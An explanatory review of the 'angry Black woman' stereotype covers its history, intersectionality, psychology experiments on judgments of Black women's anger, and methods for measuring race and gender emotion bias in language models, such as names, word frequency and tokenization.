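# Intersectional emotion associations of race and gender: how anger and other emotions are attached to Black women in text, and how this is measured

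## The stereotype of the angry Black woman and the terms of the research

The angry Black woman stereotype is the belief that Black women are by nature angry, loud and hostile. It is mainly American, and many writers call it the Sapphire stereotype, after a character in a radio comedy. Many other stereotypes also attach a feeling to a social group, such as the beliefs that women are fearful or that Asian people are meek. Psychologists study these beliefs in people, and computer scientists look for traces of them in software trained on large amounts of human writing.

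Kamruzzaman, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Race, Feeling Bias*, give an example of such a trace. They described one event, a former friend spreading negative rumours about someone, and asked LLaVA-13B, a model that takes both text and pictures, which emotion the person would mainly feel. The model answered betrayal for a White man, anger for a Black man, and sadness for an Asian woman. However, the questions also differed in how they presented the person's group, which appeared in words for the White man, only in a photograph for the Black man, and in both for the Asian woman. The example therefore illustrates a pattern but does not prove that race or gender produced it. It also includes no Black woman, and it is not obvious how to infer the model's answer for one from the other three.

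Emotion attribution is the task of saying which emotion a described person feels or would feel in a situation. *Angry Men, Sad Women* (2024) applied it to gender alone, with events such as a serious argument with a dear person. There is usually no correct answer, because people react differently to an argument or a rumour. Kamruzzaman and colleagues therefore hold that a fair model gives the same answer for everyone unless race, skin tone or gender has some bearing on the event itself.

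### Where the stereotype comes from

The Jim Crow Museum's *The Sapphire Caricature* traces the figure to the "sassy mammies" of popular culture from the 1800s to the mid-1900s. These fictional servants ruled their own homes and could scold white people, at a time when a real Black person risked a beating, jail or death for arguing with one. Their scolding was harmless because they were loyal, and it suggested to audiences that slavery and segregation could not have been very oppressive.

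The name Sapphire came from *Amos 'n' Andy*, a comedy that ran on radio from 1928 to 1960, with interruptions, and on television from 1951 to 1953. Two white actors, Freeman Gosden and Charles Correll, created it and played the title characters by mimicking Black speech. Sapphire Stevens regularly berated her husband, George "Kingfish" Stevens, a con artist, for avoiding work. She was angry only at him, and the scripts gave her plenty of reason to be. Later comedies also paired a sharp-tongued woman with a flawed man, as *Sanford and Son* did in the 1970s with Aunt Esther and Fred. The sociologist Sue Jewell argued in 1993 that the Sapphire image requires a Black man for her to put down.

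Over some eighty years, the stereotype changed from a wife's quarrel with a particular husband to a general disposition that needs no particular target or cause. In the action film *Coffy* (1973), Pam Grier plays a nurse who is angry about injustice and takes revenge on drug dealers, mobsters and corrupt police. In 2008, when Michelle Obama told a rally in Milwaukee that she was proud of her country for the first time in her adult life, commentators painted her as ungrateful and angry, supposedly at the whole country. This change matters for measuring the stereotype, because counting the word "angry" does not distinguish a woman with a grievance from one the writer considers angry by nature.

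The museum also says the caricature serves to punish Black women who are not passive and servile. It works partly because people describe the same conduct differently depending on the woman's race. The museum quotes a blogger's example in which a white woman is called "independent" and a Black woman "emasculating".

In *Black Feminist Thought*, the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins calls stereotypes of Black women "controlling images", which make racism, sexism and poverty look like a natural part of life. The phrase "angry Black woman" is not on her list of these images, as Public Seminar (2016) points out. The closest image on the list is the matriarch, the "bad" Black mother, contrasted with the "good", obedient mammy. A 1965 government report, *The Negro Family*, spread the image of the matriarch widely. Its thesis was that Black mothers who worked too much outside the home caused their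 children to fail at school, and that these "overly aggressive, unfeminine women" drove their men away. Collins notes that this thesis appeared in the middle of Black activism, and just as the women's movement was developing its critique of patriarchy.

Collins returned to the subject in *Black Sexual Politics* (2004), where she gave social class a large role. In her account, the word "bitch" marks poor and working-class Black women who lack "middle-class passivity and submissiveness". A Black professional woman may be aggressive only for her employer's benefit, and ambition for herself is unacceptable. Collins mostly describes aggression and dominance, which are ways of behaving, so a test built on those words may not agree with a test built on words for the emotion of anger. A cue meant to evoke a Black woman may also evoke a poor Black woman in particular, in which case some of what looks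 like an effect of race or gender is an effect of class.

In her 2011 book *Sister Citizen*, the political scientist Melissa Harris-Perry groups Sapphire with the mammy and the hypersexual Jezebel as the most harmful images of Black women. She is most concerned that when a Black woman complains of unfair treatment, listeners who label her irrationally angry no longer need to consider the complaint, even though she may be right.

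### Why the stereotype does not fit the one about women

By contrast, the common stereotype of women in general associates them with sadness, fear and warmth, and associates anger with men. Kamruzzaman and colleagues connect this with rank, since people read anger as a sign of dominance, and sadness and fear as signs of submission. They also draw on a philosophical argument that to be angry is to perceive an injustice towards oneself or something one values, so others tend to accept a person's anger only if they already grant that person some standing. That would explain why people can see a White man's anger as masculine but a woman's as hysterical. As an example, they note that Serena Williams's outburst in the 2018 US Open tennis final drew a very different response from John McEnroe's racket smashing, which audiences found entertaining. A comparison of two players from different eras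 is weak evidence, but it illustrates what the argument predicts.

Collins's history suggests that the stereotype of "women" never covered all women. The nineteenth-century ideal of "true womanhood", which consisted of piety, purity, submissiveness and domesticity, was meant for propertied and middle-class White women. Black women faced the mammy and related stereotypes instead. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989) made a similar criticism of the feminist theory of her day. Feminist theorists often wrote that society teaches everyone to see men as powerful and women as passive. Crenshaw replied that, because of racism, people do not view Black men as powerful, "nor are Black women seen as passive".

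Black women face an expectation of emotional restraint as well as anger. The "strong Black woman" is independent, looks after everyone else and keeps her own feelings in check. Harris-Perry treats this image as a way for Black women to push back against older caricatures, and many Black Americans take pride in it, though it harms women who need help and feel unable to ask for it. The image competes with the angry stereotype because restraint is close to the opposite of an outburst. A writer or a model that has learned both could describe the same woman as furious in one passage and as calm and enduring in the next. A study that measures only anger would miss the association with restraint.

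### Intersectionality, main effects and interactions

Crenshaw's article named intersectionality, the idea that the treatment of people in several social categories cannot be predicted from each category alone. Her leading case was *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, in which five Black women sued the company over its seniority system. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and all of those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a later seniority-based layoff. The court would hear a claim about race or a claim about sex, "but not a combination of both". It found no sex discrimination because the company had been hiring women all along, although those women were white. It also dismissed the race claim and recommended joining it to another suit, which the plaintiffs said would defeat the purpose of theirs. By the same reasoning, an employer who never hired Black women could answer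 a charge of sex discrimination by pointing to its white women and a charge of race discrimination by pointing to its Black men.

In a second case, *Moore v Hughes Helicopters*, the court made the opposite mistake. Because Moore complained of being passed over for promotion as a Black woman, the court would not let her represent all women or use the company's overall figures on sex and race. She could use only the figures for Black women, who had held between 0 and 2.2 percent of first-level supervisory posts in the years at issue. It was almost impossible to make a statistical case with so few people. Researchers have the same problem when they split their data by race and gender and the group they want to study is the smallest.

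Crenshaw compared discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where cars from any direction, or from all of them at once, can cause an accident. She argued that a Black woman may face the discrimination white women face, the discrimination Black men face, or both combined. She may also face discrimination specific to Black women, which is "not the sum of race and sex discrimination". Stereotypes of Black women are likewise not simply the sum of stereotypes about race and gender. The Sapphire figure is an angry Black woman, whereas adding a belief that Black people are angry to a belief that women are timid would produce one with a middling temper.

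Statisticians describe this more exactly with two terms, main effect and interaction. Suppose people rate how angry four strangers seem: a Black woman, a Black man, a White woman and a White man. A main effect is the difference one category makes, averaged over the other. The main effect of race, for example, is how much angrier the two Black strangers seem on average than the two White ones. An interaction is the part of a group's score that the separate effects of race and gender, added together, don't account for.

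"Black women score highest on anger" and "race and gender interact" are separate findings, and a study can have either without the other. Suppose raters find Black people somewhat angrier than White people, by the same amount for women as for men, and men somewhat angrier than women, by the same amount in both races. They then rate Black women angrier than White women, and a researcher who compared only those two groups might report evidence of the angry Black woman stereotype. But race and gender don't interact here, because the raters' belief applies equally to all Black people. Now suppose raters see White women as much milder than White men, but Black women as exactly as angry as Black men. Race and gender do interact in this case, even though Black women don't score higher than every other group.

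These terms only partly fit Crenshaw's idea of intersectionality. She was writing about whose injuries a court would recognise and who had defined the categories. A statistical interaction is a departure from the sum of the separate effects of race and gender, and it does not show what caused that departure.

Crenshaw also argued that the phrase "Blacks and women" often leaves out Black women, because the speaker is thinking of Black men and white women. If readers and models make the same connections, a test that uses the phrase "Black people" may largely measure an association with Black men.

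### Four claims that people run together

"Black women are angry" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

- Black women feel more anger than other people do. Only their own reports, or some other measure of their inner state, could support this.
- Black women express more anger. Here the evidence would be observations of what people say and do, ideally when the provocation is the same.
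- Other people judge Black women to be angrier. The usual test is an experiment that holds the behaviour constant and varies who performs it.
- Text describes Black women as angrier. To check this, researchers count and compare words, or examine what software has learned from them.

None of these implies the next. A woman who lives by the strong Black woman ideal may feel very angry without showing it. An observer who expects anger may see it in a neutral face. A writer may put "angry" next to "Black woman" to attack the stereotype, but a simple word count will record this as another instance of the stereotype. On felt anger, *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), a study of software that detects emotion in African American Vernacular English, cites J. Celeste Walley-Jean's 2009 exploration of anger in young African American women. Walley-Jean calls the angry Black woman a myth in the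 title of that work.

In public argument, people easily confuse the four. The Jim Crow Museum quotes the Fox commentator Cal Thomas, who in 2008 began with the image of angry Black women on television. He named two members of Congress, then turned to the women on the local news, who were usually angry because "they've had a son who has been shot", a reason that would make a parent of any race angry. From this he concluded that "you don't really have a profile of non-angry black women". He had moved from what broadcasters choose to show to something close to a claim about what Black women are like.

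### How text comes into it

Most of the research on language technology concerns the last of the four claims, and it involves text at several stages. The first is collections of books, news, web pages and social media posts, which reflect their writers' beliefs. Software uses these collections to compute vectors, lists of numbers that place words close together when they appear in similar contexts. Developers also build emotion classifiers, models that take a text and return emotion labels or intensity scores. They usually do this by training a language model further on examples that people have labelled, so the classifiers also reflect the labellers' judgments. The last stage is large language models, which generate answers to questions and write stories.

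*Blacks is to Anger as Whites is to Joy?* (2023) gives examples from the classifier stage, using matched sentences that are identical except for the word that names the group. The classifier labels "White people are very ambitious as a whole" as joy and the same sentence about Black people as anger. It labels "Men know how to drive" as joy and the same sentence about women as fear. Changing the race moved the label to anger and changing the gender moved it to fear, so these pairs don't show which label a sentence about Black women would get.

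## Experiments on how people judge Black women's anger

Psychologists can show everyone the same outburst and change only who has it, just as matched sentences are used to test software. Much of this research changed only the person's gender. In *Favorable Evaluations of Black and White Women's Workplace Anger*, McCormick-Huhn and Shields (2021) set out to repeat one such experiment, by Brescoll and Uhlmann (2008). People in the 2008 experiment gave an angry White woman less status and a smaller salary than an angry White man, thought her less competent, and were more likely to see her as an emotional person.

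A White woman who shouts at work breaks the expectation that women are warm, whereas a Black woman who shouts fits the expectation that Black women are angry. People might therefore not penalize the Black woman, because her anger doesn't surprise them, or they might penalize her for confirming a bad stereotype. Three papers published between 2020 and 2022 offer evidence on this question, and their results all differ.

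### Anger put down to personality

In *Race and Reactions to Women's Expressions of Anger at Work*, Motro, Evans and colleagues (2022) found a penalty for anger specific to Black women, using two experiments with 555 people in all. Jon Evans describes the method in an interview with Maina, *How racism holds Black women back from leadership positions*. For the first experiment, they filmed actors playing employees whose supervisor tells them their work is poor. The employee was a Black woman, a White woman, a Black man or a White man, and all four used the same script. In one version the employee disagreed calmly, and in the other they raised their voice in obvious anger. Each of 302 business students watched one video, then judged whether the reaction came from the person or the situation, how well the employee performed, and whether the employee would make a good leader.

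Viewers attributed the Black woman's anger to her character more than they did anyone else's, and this was associated with lower ratings of her performance and leadership. They judged Black men and White men alike. This pattern is an interaction between race and gender, because a general belief that Black people are angry would also have counted against the Black men, and a general dislike of angry women would also have counted against the White women.

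No two actors deliver a script in the same way, and viewers of the films may have disliked one actor's face or manner. Motro and colleagues therefore ran the second experiment with sound only and with women only. According to a university release on Newswise, the listeners heard an employee telling off a coworker. The researchers named the employee Lakeisha or Claire and did not mention her race, which more than 97 percent of listeners identified correctly. Again, listeners were more likely to attribute the Black woman's anger to her personality. This time the researchers also tested whether the stereotype had come to listeners' minds, and found that this helped explain the result. Because the experiment included no men, it can't show whether a Black man's anger would have brought some other stereotype to mind.

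Motro and colleagues explain these findings with parallel-constraint-satisfaction theory. According to this theory, people forming an impression weigh a stereotype and the behaviour in front of them at the same time, and settle on an interpretation that fits both. The researchers propose that hearing the woman's anger brings the stereotype to mind, which leads listeners to blame her personality and then rate her lower. The experimenters controlled only who spoke and whether she was angry. The evidence for the later steps comes from the same listeners' answers, and a listener who had already decided that she was a poor employee might blame her personality for that reason.

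These ratings measure whether people thought the woman was angry because of what had happened or because of the kind of person she is, not how angry she seemed. This distinction is close to the core of the modern Sapphire stereotype.

### The same penalty for every race

Marshburn, Cochran and colleagues (2020), in *Workplace Anger Costs Women Irrespective of Race*, used a few lines of text instead of the actors that Motro and colleagues used. Students at a university in southern California played a human resources manager and read a summary of an applicant for a marketing job. The summary stated the applicant's race (White, Black, Asian or Latino) and gender (male or female) and gave a matching name, such as Latoya Moore or DeShawn Thomas. In the last line, the applicant became either angry or sad when a coworker challenged them. Each student read one of the sixteen versions. The researchers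 removed students who failed an attention check or misremembered the applicant's race or gender, which left 630 of the original 930.

The students rated angry applicants as more competent than sad ones (4.24 against 4.00 on a five-point scale), but did not rate them higher in status. The researchers measured status by combining ratings of deserved status, power and independence with a suggested salary. On a standardised scale where 0 is about average, angry women scored −0.24, angry men 0.05, sad women 0.11 and sad men 0.13. There was an interaction between gender and emotion, but it explained only about 1 percent of the variation in status.

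Race did not detectably change this pattern (p = 0.78). The averages for Black and White applicants show how much room that leaves:

| Applicant | Status if angry | Status if sad | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black woman | −0.11 | 0.10 | −0.21 |
| White woman | −0.41 | 0.09 | −0.50 |
| Black man | 0.41 | 0.24 | +0.17 |
| White man | −0.20 | 0.24 | −0.44 |

The penalty for anger was, if anything, larger for the White woman than for the Black woman. But each of the women's averages comes from only 31 to 37 students, so the difference of 0.29 between the two penalties has a standard error of about 0.25 and could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with a much larger penalty for White women and also with a slightly larger one for Black women. At the upper end of the paper's own confidence interval, the three-way interaction explains 1 percent of the variation, which is as much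 as the gender effect that gave the paper its title. "Irrespective of race" is therefore a fair description of the averages but too strong as a conclusion.

Marshburn and colleagues also suggest that two processes could produce equal penalties. Students may have marked down the White woman for breaking a flattering stereotype and the Black woman for confirming an unflattering one. They cite an earlier study in which people saw angry Black women as more hostile and aggressive than angry White women, but equally competent. If that is right, a test that measures only status or competence could miss the stereotype completely.

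### Angry women rated above angry men

McCormick-Huhn and Shields found the opposite of what they expected in four studies with 1,095 people, run in the winter and spring of 2018. The studies used storyboards drawn like pages of a graphic novel. In them, an employee learns that a project has gone to someone else and complains angrily about it on the phone while two coworkers overhear. In some versions, one coworker then calls the employee oversensitive or defends the employee.

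The first two studies compared a White woman with a White man. A sample of 234 students found the woman's anger more appropriate than the man's, thought her less emotional by nature, and gave her more status. These differences were around a third of a standard deviation. A sample of 268 online workers gave similar answers.

The other two studies compared a Black woman with a White man. In one, 297 online workers gave the Black woman 0.39 points more status on a seven-point scale and rated her 0.37 points less emotional by nature. When the researchers repeated this with 296 others, the gaps grew to 0.77 and 0.72 points, and participants also offered her about $5,200 more in salary.

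McCormick-Huhn and Shields think the #MeToo movement, then at its height in the news, had changed how people saw women's anger at work. As evidence, they note that the effect depended on participants' beliefs. In the first of the two studies with a Black woman, people who strongly agreed that women get fewer opportunities at work gave her 0.73 points more status than the man. Those who agreed least gave her 0.08 points more, which was not a significant difference. This fits their explanation, but they had no sample from before the movement, and people could hold that belief for many other reasons.

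The design has two further gaps. Every main character was angry, so the angry women can't be compared with calm ones, and participants may have favoured the women for reasons unrelated to anger. Also, none of the studies compared a Black woman with a White woman or a Black man. McCormick-Huhn and Shields chose White men as the comparison because they wanted to know how women fare against the group that gains most from anger. But a Black woman and a White man differ in both race and gender, so the result can't be separated into a race effect, a gender effect and an interaction.

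### Why the results disagree

| | Comparison | What provokes the anger | Outcome for Black women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motro and colleagues | Black and White women and men, angry or calm | Criticism from a supervisor | More blame on personality, lower performance and leadership ratings |
| Marshburn and colleagues | Women and men of four races, angry or sad | A challenge from a coworker | Lower status when angry, as for other women |
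| McCormick-Huhn and Shields | Black woman and White man, both angry | Loss of a project, for no clear reason | More status, less blame on personality |

The results conflict partly because the studies asked different questions. Marshburn and colleagues never asked students to explain the applicant's anger, so their result doesn't contradict the finding that people blame a Black woman's anger on her personality. The studies also compared anger with different baselines. One was sadness, which carries its own stigma at work, and the other was calm disagreement, which probably doesn't.

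The other two papers' findings about personality do conflict, most plausibly because the provocations differed. An employee who shouts after hearing that their work is poor may look as if they can't take criticism. An employee who loses a project without explanation may have suffered an injustice, and many people in 2018 would have suspected discrimination. If so, the stereotype affects judgments mostly when the anger seems unjustified, and a visible grievance can cancel its effect. None of the three papers varied only the provocation, so this explanation remains a guess.

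The participants also differed. Of the students in the 2020 study, 14 percent were White and 2 percent were Black, while about three quarters of those in the 2018 studies were White. Marshburn and colleagues suggest that a mostly Asian and Latino sample may not share White Americans' stereotypes. Stanford psychologist Brian Lowery and his co-authors found that the race of the person judging mattered in reactions to Christine Blasey Ford and Anita Hill, as reported in Social Science Space's *How Race Influences and Amplifies Backlash Against Outspoken Women* (2022). White people's sexism made them harsher on Blasey Ford, who is White, but did not affect their view of Hill, who is Black. Black people's sexism made them harsher on Hill but did not affect their view of Blasey Ford.

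However, Evans told Maina that the viewers' race and gender made no difference to their judgments. McKie's undergraduate thesis, *"Angry Black Women" vs. Angered Black Women* (2026), also found that participants' race had no significant effect on how much they saw an angry Black woman as the stereotype. Her study had no White or male character for comparison, so the result concerns only differences among participants.

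The studies' dates explain less. The #MeToo account predicts kinder judgments after 2017, but the paper that found the harshest judgments of Black women is the most recent. However, publication dates only roughly indicate when people took part.

Some researchers have also treated dominance as a stand-in for anger. In 2012 Robert Livingston and colleagues reported that people gave lower leadership ratings to dominant White women and dominant Black men, but not to dominant Black women or White men. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Black Women Leaders Approved for Assertiveness in the Workplace*, participants saw a photograph of an invented executive and read an account of a meeting with a subordinate. The Conversation's *Intersectionality* reports that there were 84 participants, none of them Black, and that the executive was described as either "tough, determined"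 or "caring, committed". The study had eight versions, so only about ten people saw each one, which is very few for testing an interaction between race, gender and dominance. Being tough with a poor performer is also part of a boss's role, so a person could approve of a woman doing that and still object to her losing her temper.

Shen, Bobocel and Becker (2025) surveyed employees about their own supervisors in two field studies. They found that the strength of the link between disrespectful treatment and employees' ratings of a leader depended on the combination of the leader's race and gender. They started from the stereotype of Black and Hispanic men as aggressive, which also dominates the research on faces.

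### Anger in faces

The workplace experiments test how people react to obvious anger, while face researchers study the earlier step of whether people see anger at all. For *Facing Prejudice*, Hugenberg and Bodenhausen (2003) made short films in which a computer-generated face changed slowly from hostile to happy. Each face had a Black and a White version that differed only in skin tone and hair. Twenty-four European American students pressed a key when they no longer saw hostility, then took the Implicit Association Test, which measures how much more easily someone pairs Black names with unpleasant words than with pleasant ones.

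Students with more implicit prejudice saw hostility last longer on the Black faces (a standardised slope of 0.46) but not reliably on the White ones (0.09). To test whether they were just slow to decide about Black faces, a second study reversed the film and showed another 24 students neutral faces becoming hostile. The more prejudiced students saw hostility sooner on the Black faces (a slope of −0.42), whereas indecision should have made them slow again. Students' stated feelings towards each group did not predict their judgements in either study.

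*Priors and prejudice* (McGovern and Otten, 2024), a review of how expectations shape perception, summarises research of this kind as showing that people detect anger more quickly in ambiguous Black faces. The 2003 study found only that people higher in implicit prejudice saw anger sooner in Black faces than people lower in it did, and its sample of 48 students was small even for that narrower claim.

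A later study only partly supports it. Hutchings and Haddock (2008), in *Look Black in Anger*, showed 82 White British students faces that could pass for Black or White. When the more prejudiced students took an angry face to be Black, they rated its anger at 8.02 out of 9, against 7.45 when they took the same kind of face to be White. The less prejudiced students showed no such gap, and the effect did not appear for faces that were clearly Black or clearly White. Hutchings and Haddock suggest that people correct themselves when a biased answer would be obvious.

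The 2003 article describes the faces' structure, skin tone and hair but not their sex, and neither team compared male faces with female ones. Maner, Kenrick and colleagues found that people put in a self-protective frame of mind saw more anger in Black male faces. Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Intergroup Processes and the Happy Face Advantage*, note that in earlier experiments on sorting happy from angry expressions, most of the Black faces were men's and most participants were White women.

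*What's in a Face?* (2016) confirmed that people tend to see male faces as angrier than female ones. Race and gender therefore both make people more likely to see a Black man as angry, but they have opposite effects on how people see a Black woman. An experiment on men can't show which effect is stronger for her.

Studies that include Black women's faces also have conflicting results. In *Interference among the Processing of Facial Emotion, Face Race, and Face Gender* (2016), participants sorted faces as happy, angry or neutral. They recognised happiness faster than anger in both Black and White women. White men were the only group whose anger they recognised as fast as happiness.

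Martin and colleagues recruited equal numbers of Black and White women and men for experiments in their 2024 paper, and found that the results depended on the participant's own group. Black participants recognised happiness faster than anger in both races, but White participants did so reliably only in White faces. The difference disappeared when each block showed faces from only one group, which suggests that it depends on the contrast between groups and not on a fixed reaction to any one of them. *Social Category Modulation of the Happy Face Advantage* (Martin, Bottomley and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to Chinese faces and participants. In its first experiment, White participants had a happy-face advantage of 51 milliseconds for White faces and 14 for Chinese ones. Some of White participants' slower recognition of happiness in Black faces may therefore be a response to any other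 group and have little to do with a stereotype of anger.

The most direct evidence on women comes from a doctoral dissertation, *Hypervigilance Toward Black Women's Anger and Its Influence on White Americans' Attitudes* (Espinel, 2025). White participants viewed Black and White women whose expressions ranged from neutral to very angry. They saw the Black women as angrier at low levels of anger and the White women as angrier at high levels. In a further study, seeing more anger in Black women was associated with greater approval of police using force against them, particularly when the women showed only a little anger.

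This reversal could explain some of the confusion in the field, because an experiment with only furious faces would find the opposite of one with faintly irritated faces, and an average over both might show no effect. However, Espinel included no men, so the result doesn't establish that the extra anger people see in a faint expression is specific to Black women.

*Masking our emotions* (2023) is the clearest counterexample. Participants mistakenly saw anger more often in White actors than in Black actors, the opposite of what the study predicted. The actors were adults showing textbook versions of several emotions, which leave less room for stereotypes to affect judgments than faint or changing expressions do.

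Studies of how adults judge children found the opposite error. PsyPost's *Study finds Black children are more likely to be misperceived* reports that 178 trainee teachers watched 72 clips of child actors and more often mistakenly saw anger in Black children. Alison Cooke and Amy Halberstadt then showed 152 parents 40 clips of children who weren't angry, according to NC State (2021). The odds of a parent wrongly seeing anger were 1.27 times as high for Black children as for White children, according to Neuroscience News' *The Older People Think a Black Child Is*. If parents misread 10 percent of the clips of White children, they would misread about 12 percent of those of Black children. The 1.27 figure covers Black girls and boys together.

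The closest thing to a meta-analysis is about pain. *What factors fuel racial bias in pain perception and treatment?* pools 40 experiments with 6,252 participants, who saw pain less readily on Black faces than on White ones. Black participants showed the same tendency. So people don't see more of every negative emotion in Black faces, and if they do see more anger, the explanation must be specific to anger.

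### What Black women report feeling

J. Celeste Walley-Jean's 2009 study of young African American women is evidence against the claim that Black women feel more anger. The women reported fewer angry feelings than others did, even about situations likely to provoke them. However, the study did not measure how other people perceive Black women, and it relied on self-reports. A woman who values restraint may play down her anger on a questionnaire as well as in life.

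*Right to be angry* surveyed 229 Black women about their experiences of gendered racism, including being treated as an angry Black woman, and about how often they felt anger, held it in or tried to control it. The hypothesis was that such treatment predicts chronic anger and the effort of suppressing it. If so, the stereotype produces some of the anger that people then cite as evidence for it. Because the survey included only Black women, it can't show whether they are angrier than other groups.

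### What a study of text can use as a human baseline

No single figure from studies of people can show whether they associate anger with Black women as software does, because the right comparison depends on what the software does.

The experiments by Motro and colleagues are the best match for testing a model that writes stories or explains people's behaviour. A researcher can give the model the scenario from those experiments and count how often it attributes the woman's anger to her character and how often to the bad news she has just received.

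A classifier that marks calm text as angry makes an error similar to that of a person who sees anger in a face that shows none. Experiments on faces have found a modest bias of this kind against Black children and a contrary result for adults. People who label the emotion in written dialect are a closer comparison, since judging a face is only loosely like judging a sentence.

The workplace experiments are a poor comparison for models that predict which emotion a person would feel, because their participants already knew that the person was angry. A study of 60 people that accompanies one language-model experiment is a closer comparison. The Implicit Association Test seems suited to comparison with word vectors, but Hugenberg and Bodenhausen's version pairs names with pleasant and unpleasant words, and many unpleasant words have nothing to do with anger.

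The human results also predict different rankings. If a model responds like the viewers of the filmed outburst, it should treat Black women differently from the other three groups. If it responds like the readers of the job summaries, it should assign lower status to angry women of all races. If it has learned the two tendencies found in the face research, to see anger in Black faces and in male faces, it should rank Black men as the angriest. A model that ranks Black men highest may therefore be reproducing a human bias quite accurately, though a different one from the bias about Black women.

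## How a test signals race and gender and defines anger

To find out which of these rankings a model follows, a researcher has to convey that someone is, say, a Black woman, and then decide what will count as anger. Either choice can change the result. The common identity cues don't all convey both race and gender:

| Cue | Example | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| First name | "Latoya feels angry" | Usually | Usually |
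| Label | "The Black woman feels angry" | Yes | Yes |
| Pronoun | "She feels angry" | No | Yes |
| Dialect | A message in African American Vernacular English | Usually | Rarely |
| Photograph | A picture of the person | Usually | Usually |

### First names

The idea of testing language models with names comes from hiring experiments. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

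Such experiments assume that readers recognise the race the researcher has in mind. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, tested this by asking 7,881 people in the United States which race they associated with various names. Shown only a first name, they read the Black names as Black 75 percent of the time and the White names as White 87 percent of the time. Adding a typically Black surname raised recognition of the Black names to 82.5 percent, and adding a typically White one lowered it to 66.5 percent.

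Whether people recognized a name as Black depended heavily on class. They did so 91.8 percent of the time for names most popular with less educated Black mothers, such as Tanisha, but 59.5 percent of the time for names most popular with highly educated Black mothers, such as Nia. A researcher who picks the names that most clearly signal a Black woman will therefore tend to pick names that also signal she is working-class. Given the role of class in Collins's account, this could easily affect a test for anger.

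People do infer class from names when a researcher asks them to. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, collected 151,899 judgments from 11,530 people. Participants expected people with typically Black names to have less education, lower incomes and a lower social class than people with typically White names. The class gap remained when the researchers stated the person's education, although it was much smaller for a degree from an Ivy League university. Bertrand and Mullainathan, by contrast, found little evidence that employers infer class from names. The two findings may be compatible, because employers have less to guess when a résumé lists schooling and jobs, information that a sentence like "Latoya feels angry" lacks.

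Language models seem to make the same inference. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) found that models identified the intended race from names almost perfectly, and that their guesses about socioeconomic status varied with race.

Whether a name's association with class is a flaw in the test depends on the research question. Crabtree and colleagues point out that assumptions about class may be part of how racial discrimination works, so matching names on class could remove some of the effect a researcher wants to measure. A researcher can check for the influence of class by running the same sentences with Tanisha and with Nia. If a model attaches anger only to Tanisha, class is a likely reason, but another is that "Nia" signals race less strongly.

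Names have other drawbacks. In Gaddis's survey, people recognised Black women's names slightly less often than Black men's (71.9 against 77.3 percent), so a study of human readers would understate an effect on Black women. Some names also bring a famous person to mind. *You are grounded!* (Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord, 2020) found that language models complete "Donald is a" quite differently from the same phrase with other names, and often more negatively. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), a set of test questions that avoids names, argues that names give no consistent signal of age, though a name that was fashionable in one decade does suggest someone born then.

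### How a rare name can look like a stereotype

Some names occur far more often than others in the text used to train a model. A rare name can end up closer to negative words than a common name does, regardless of what anyone wrote about the people who have these names. This happens because people use positive words more often than negative ones, and software that computes word vectors tends to place words of similar frequency near each other, whatever they mean.

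van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, found this in tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. They used an association test, which measures whether the vectors of Black names lie closer to unpleasant words than those of White names do. Areas with more anti-Black bias on this test also had more implicit bias among residents (a standardised coefficient of 0.23). Once the researchers controlled for how often Black names appeared relative to White ones, the coefficient fell to 0.06 and was no longer significant. Much the same happened with four other measures of racial attitudes and segregation. This doesn't mean that every association with Black names is false, but here the test mostly measured how rare the names were.

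The problem is worst for Black women. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, counted first names in reconstructions of four collections of training text. The median name in each group occurred this many times:

| Training text | Black women | White women | Black men | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | 1,034 | 2,142 | 12,138 | 13,593 |
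| BookCorpus | 578 | 1,191 | 2,644 | 3,074 |
| Wikipedia | 1,566 | 5,968 | 21,857 | 28,455 |
| C4 | 16,843 | 41,710 | 125,743 | 163,014 |

White women's names are two to four times as common as Black women's, while White men's are at most about 1.3 times as common as Black men's. This difference in name frequency alone could create a racial gap among women and almost none among men. A researcher would probably take that pattern as evidence of a stereotype specific to Black women.

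How much a name's rarity matters depends on the model and the word list. In BERT, an early language model, Wolfe and Caliskan found that rarer minority names were closer to unpleasant words (a correlation of 0.49 between frequency and pleasantness). But with a shorter list of pleasant and unpleasant words, the correlation in BERT was about zero, as it was in GPT-2 with either list.

Rarity also affects how a model splits a name into tokens, the pieces of text it processes. A common name is usually one token, while a rare one is several. BERT keeps 31 percent of White women's names whole but only 8 percent of Black women's. In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) separated the effect of tokenization from those of race and gender by sorting 686 names into groups that matched on two of these factors and differed on the third. They gave BERT multiple-choice questions about everyday social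 situations and recorded, for each name, which words in the wrong answers led BERT to choose them.

Black and White women's names produced completely distinguishable patterns of errors even when every name was a single token. Names of the same race and gender did too when they had different numbers of tokens. Race therefore has an effect of its own, but a study that uses rare Black names and common White ones can't show how much of its result is due to race. Matching the two lists on frequency and number of tokens would help.

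### Labels, pronouns, dialect and photographs

A label such as "a Black woman" avoids most of these problems, since nobody has to guess the group and the words are common, but it makes race and gender conspicuous. A model trained on essays about the angry Black woman stereotype may repeat the stereotype when given the phrase. A model trained to avoid offence may instead give the same careful answer for every group, or refuse. If it refuses more often for one group, the remaining answers can't be compared fairly. Labels are also less natural for some groups than for others, because a writer who means a White woman will often just write "a woman". In association tests on sentences, *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found significant results more often with names than with group terms.

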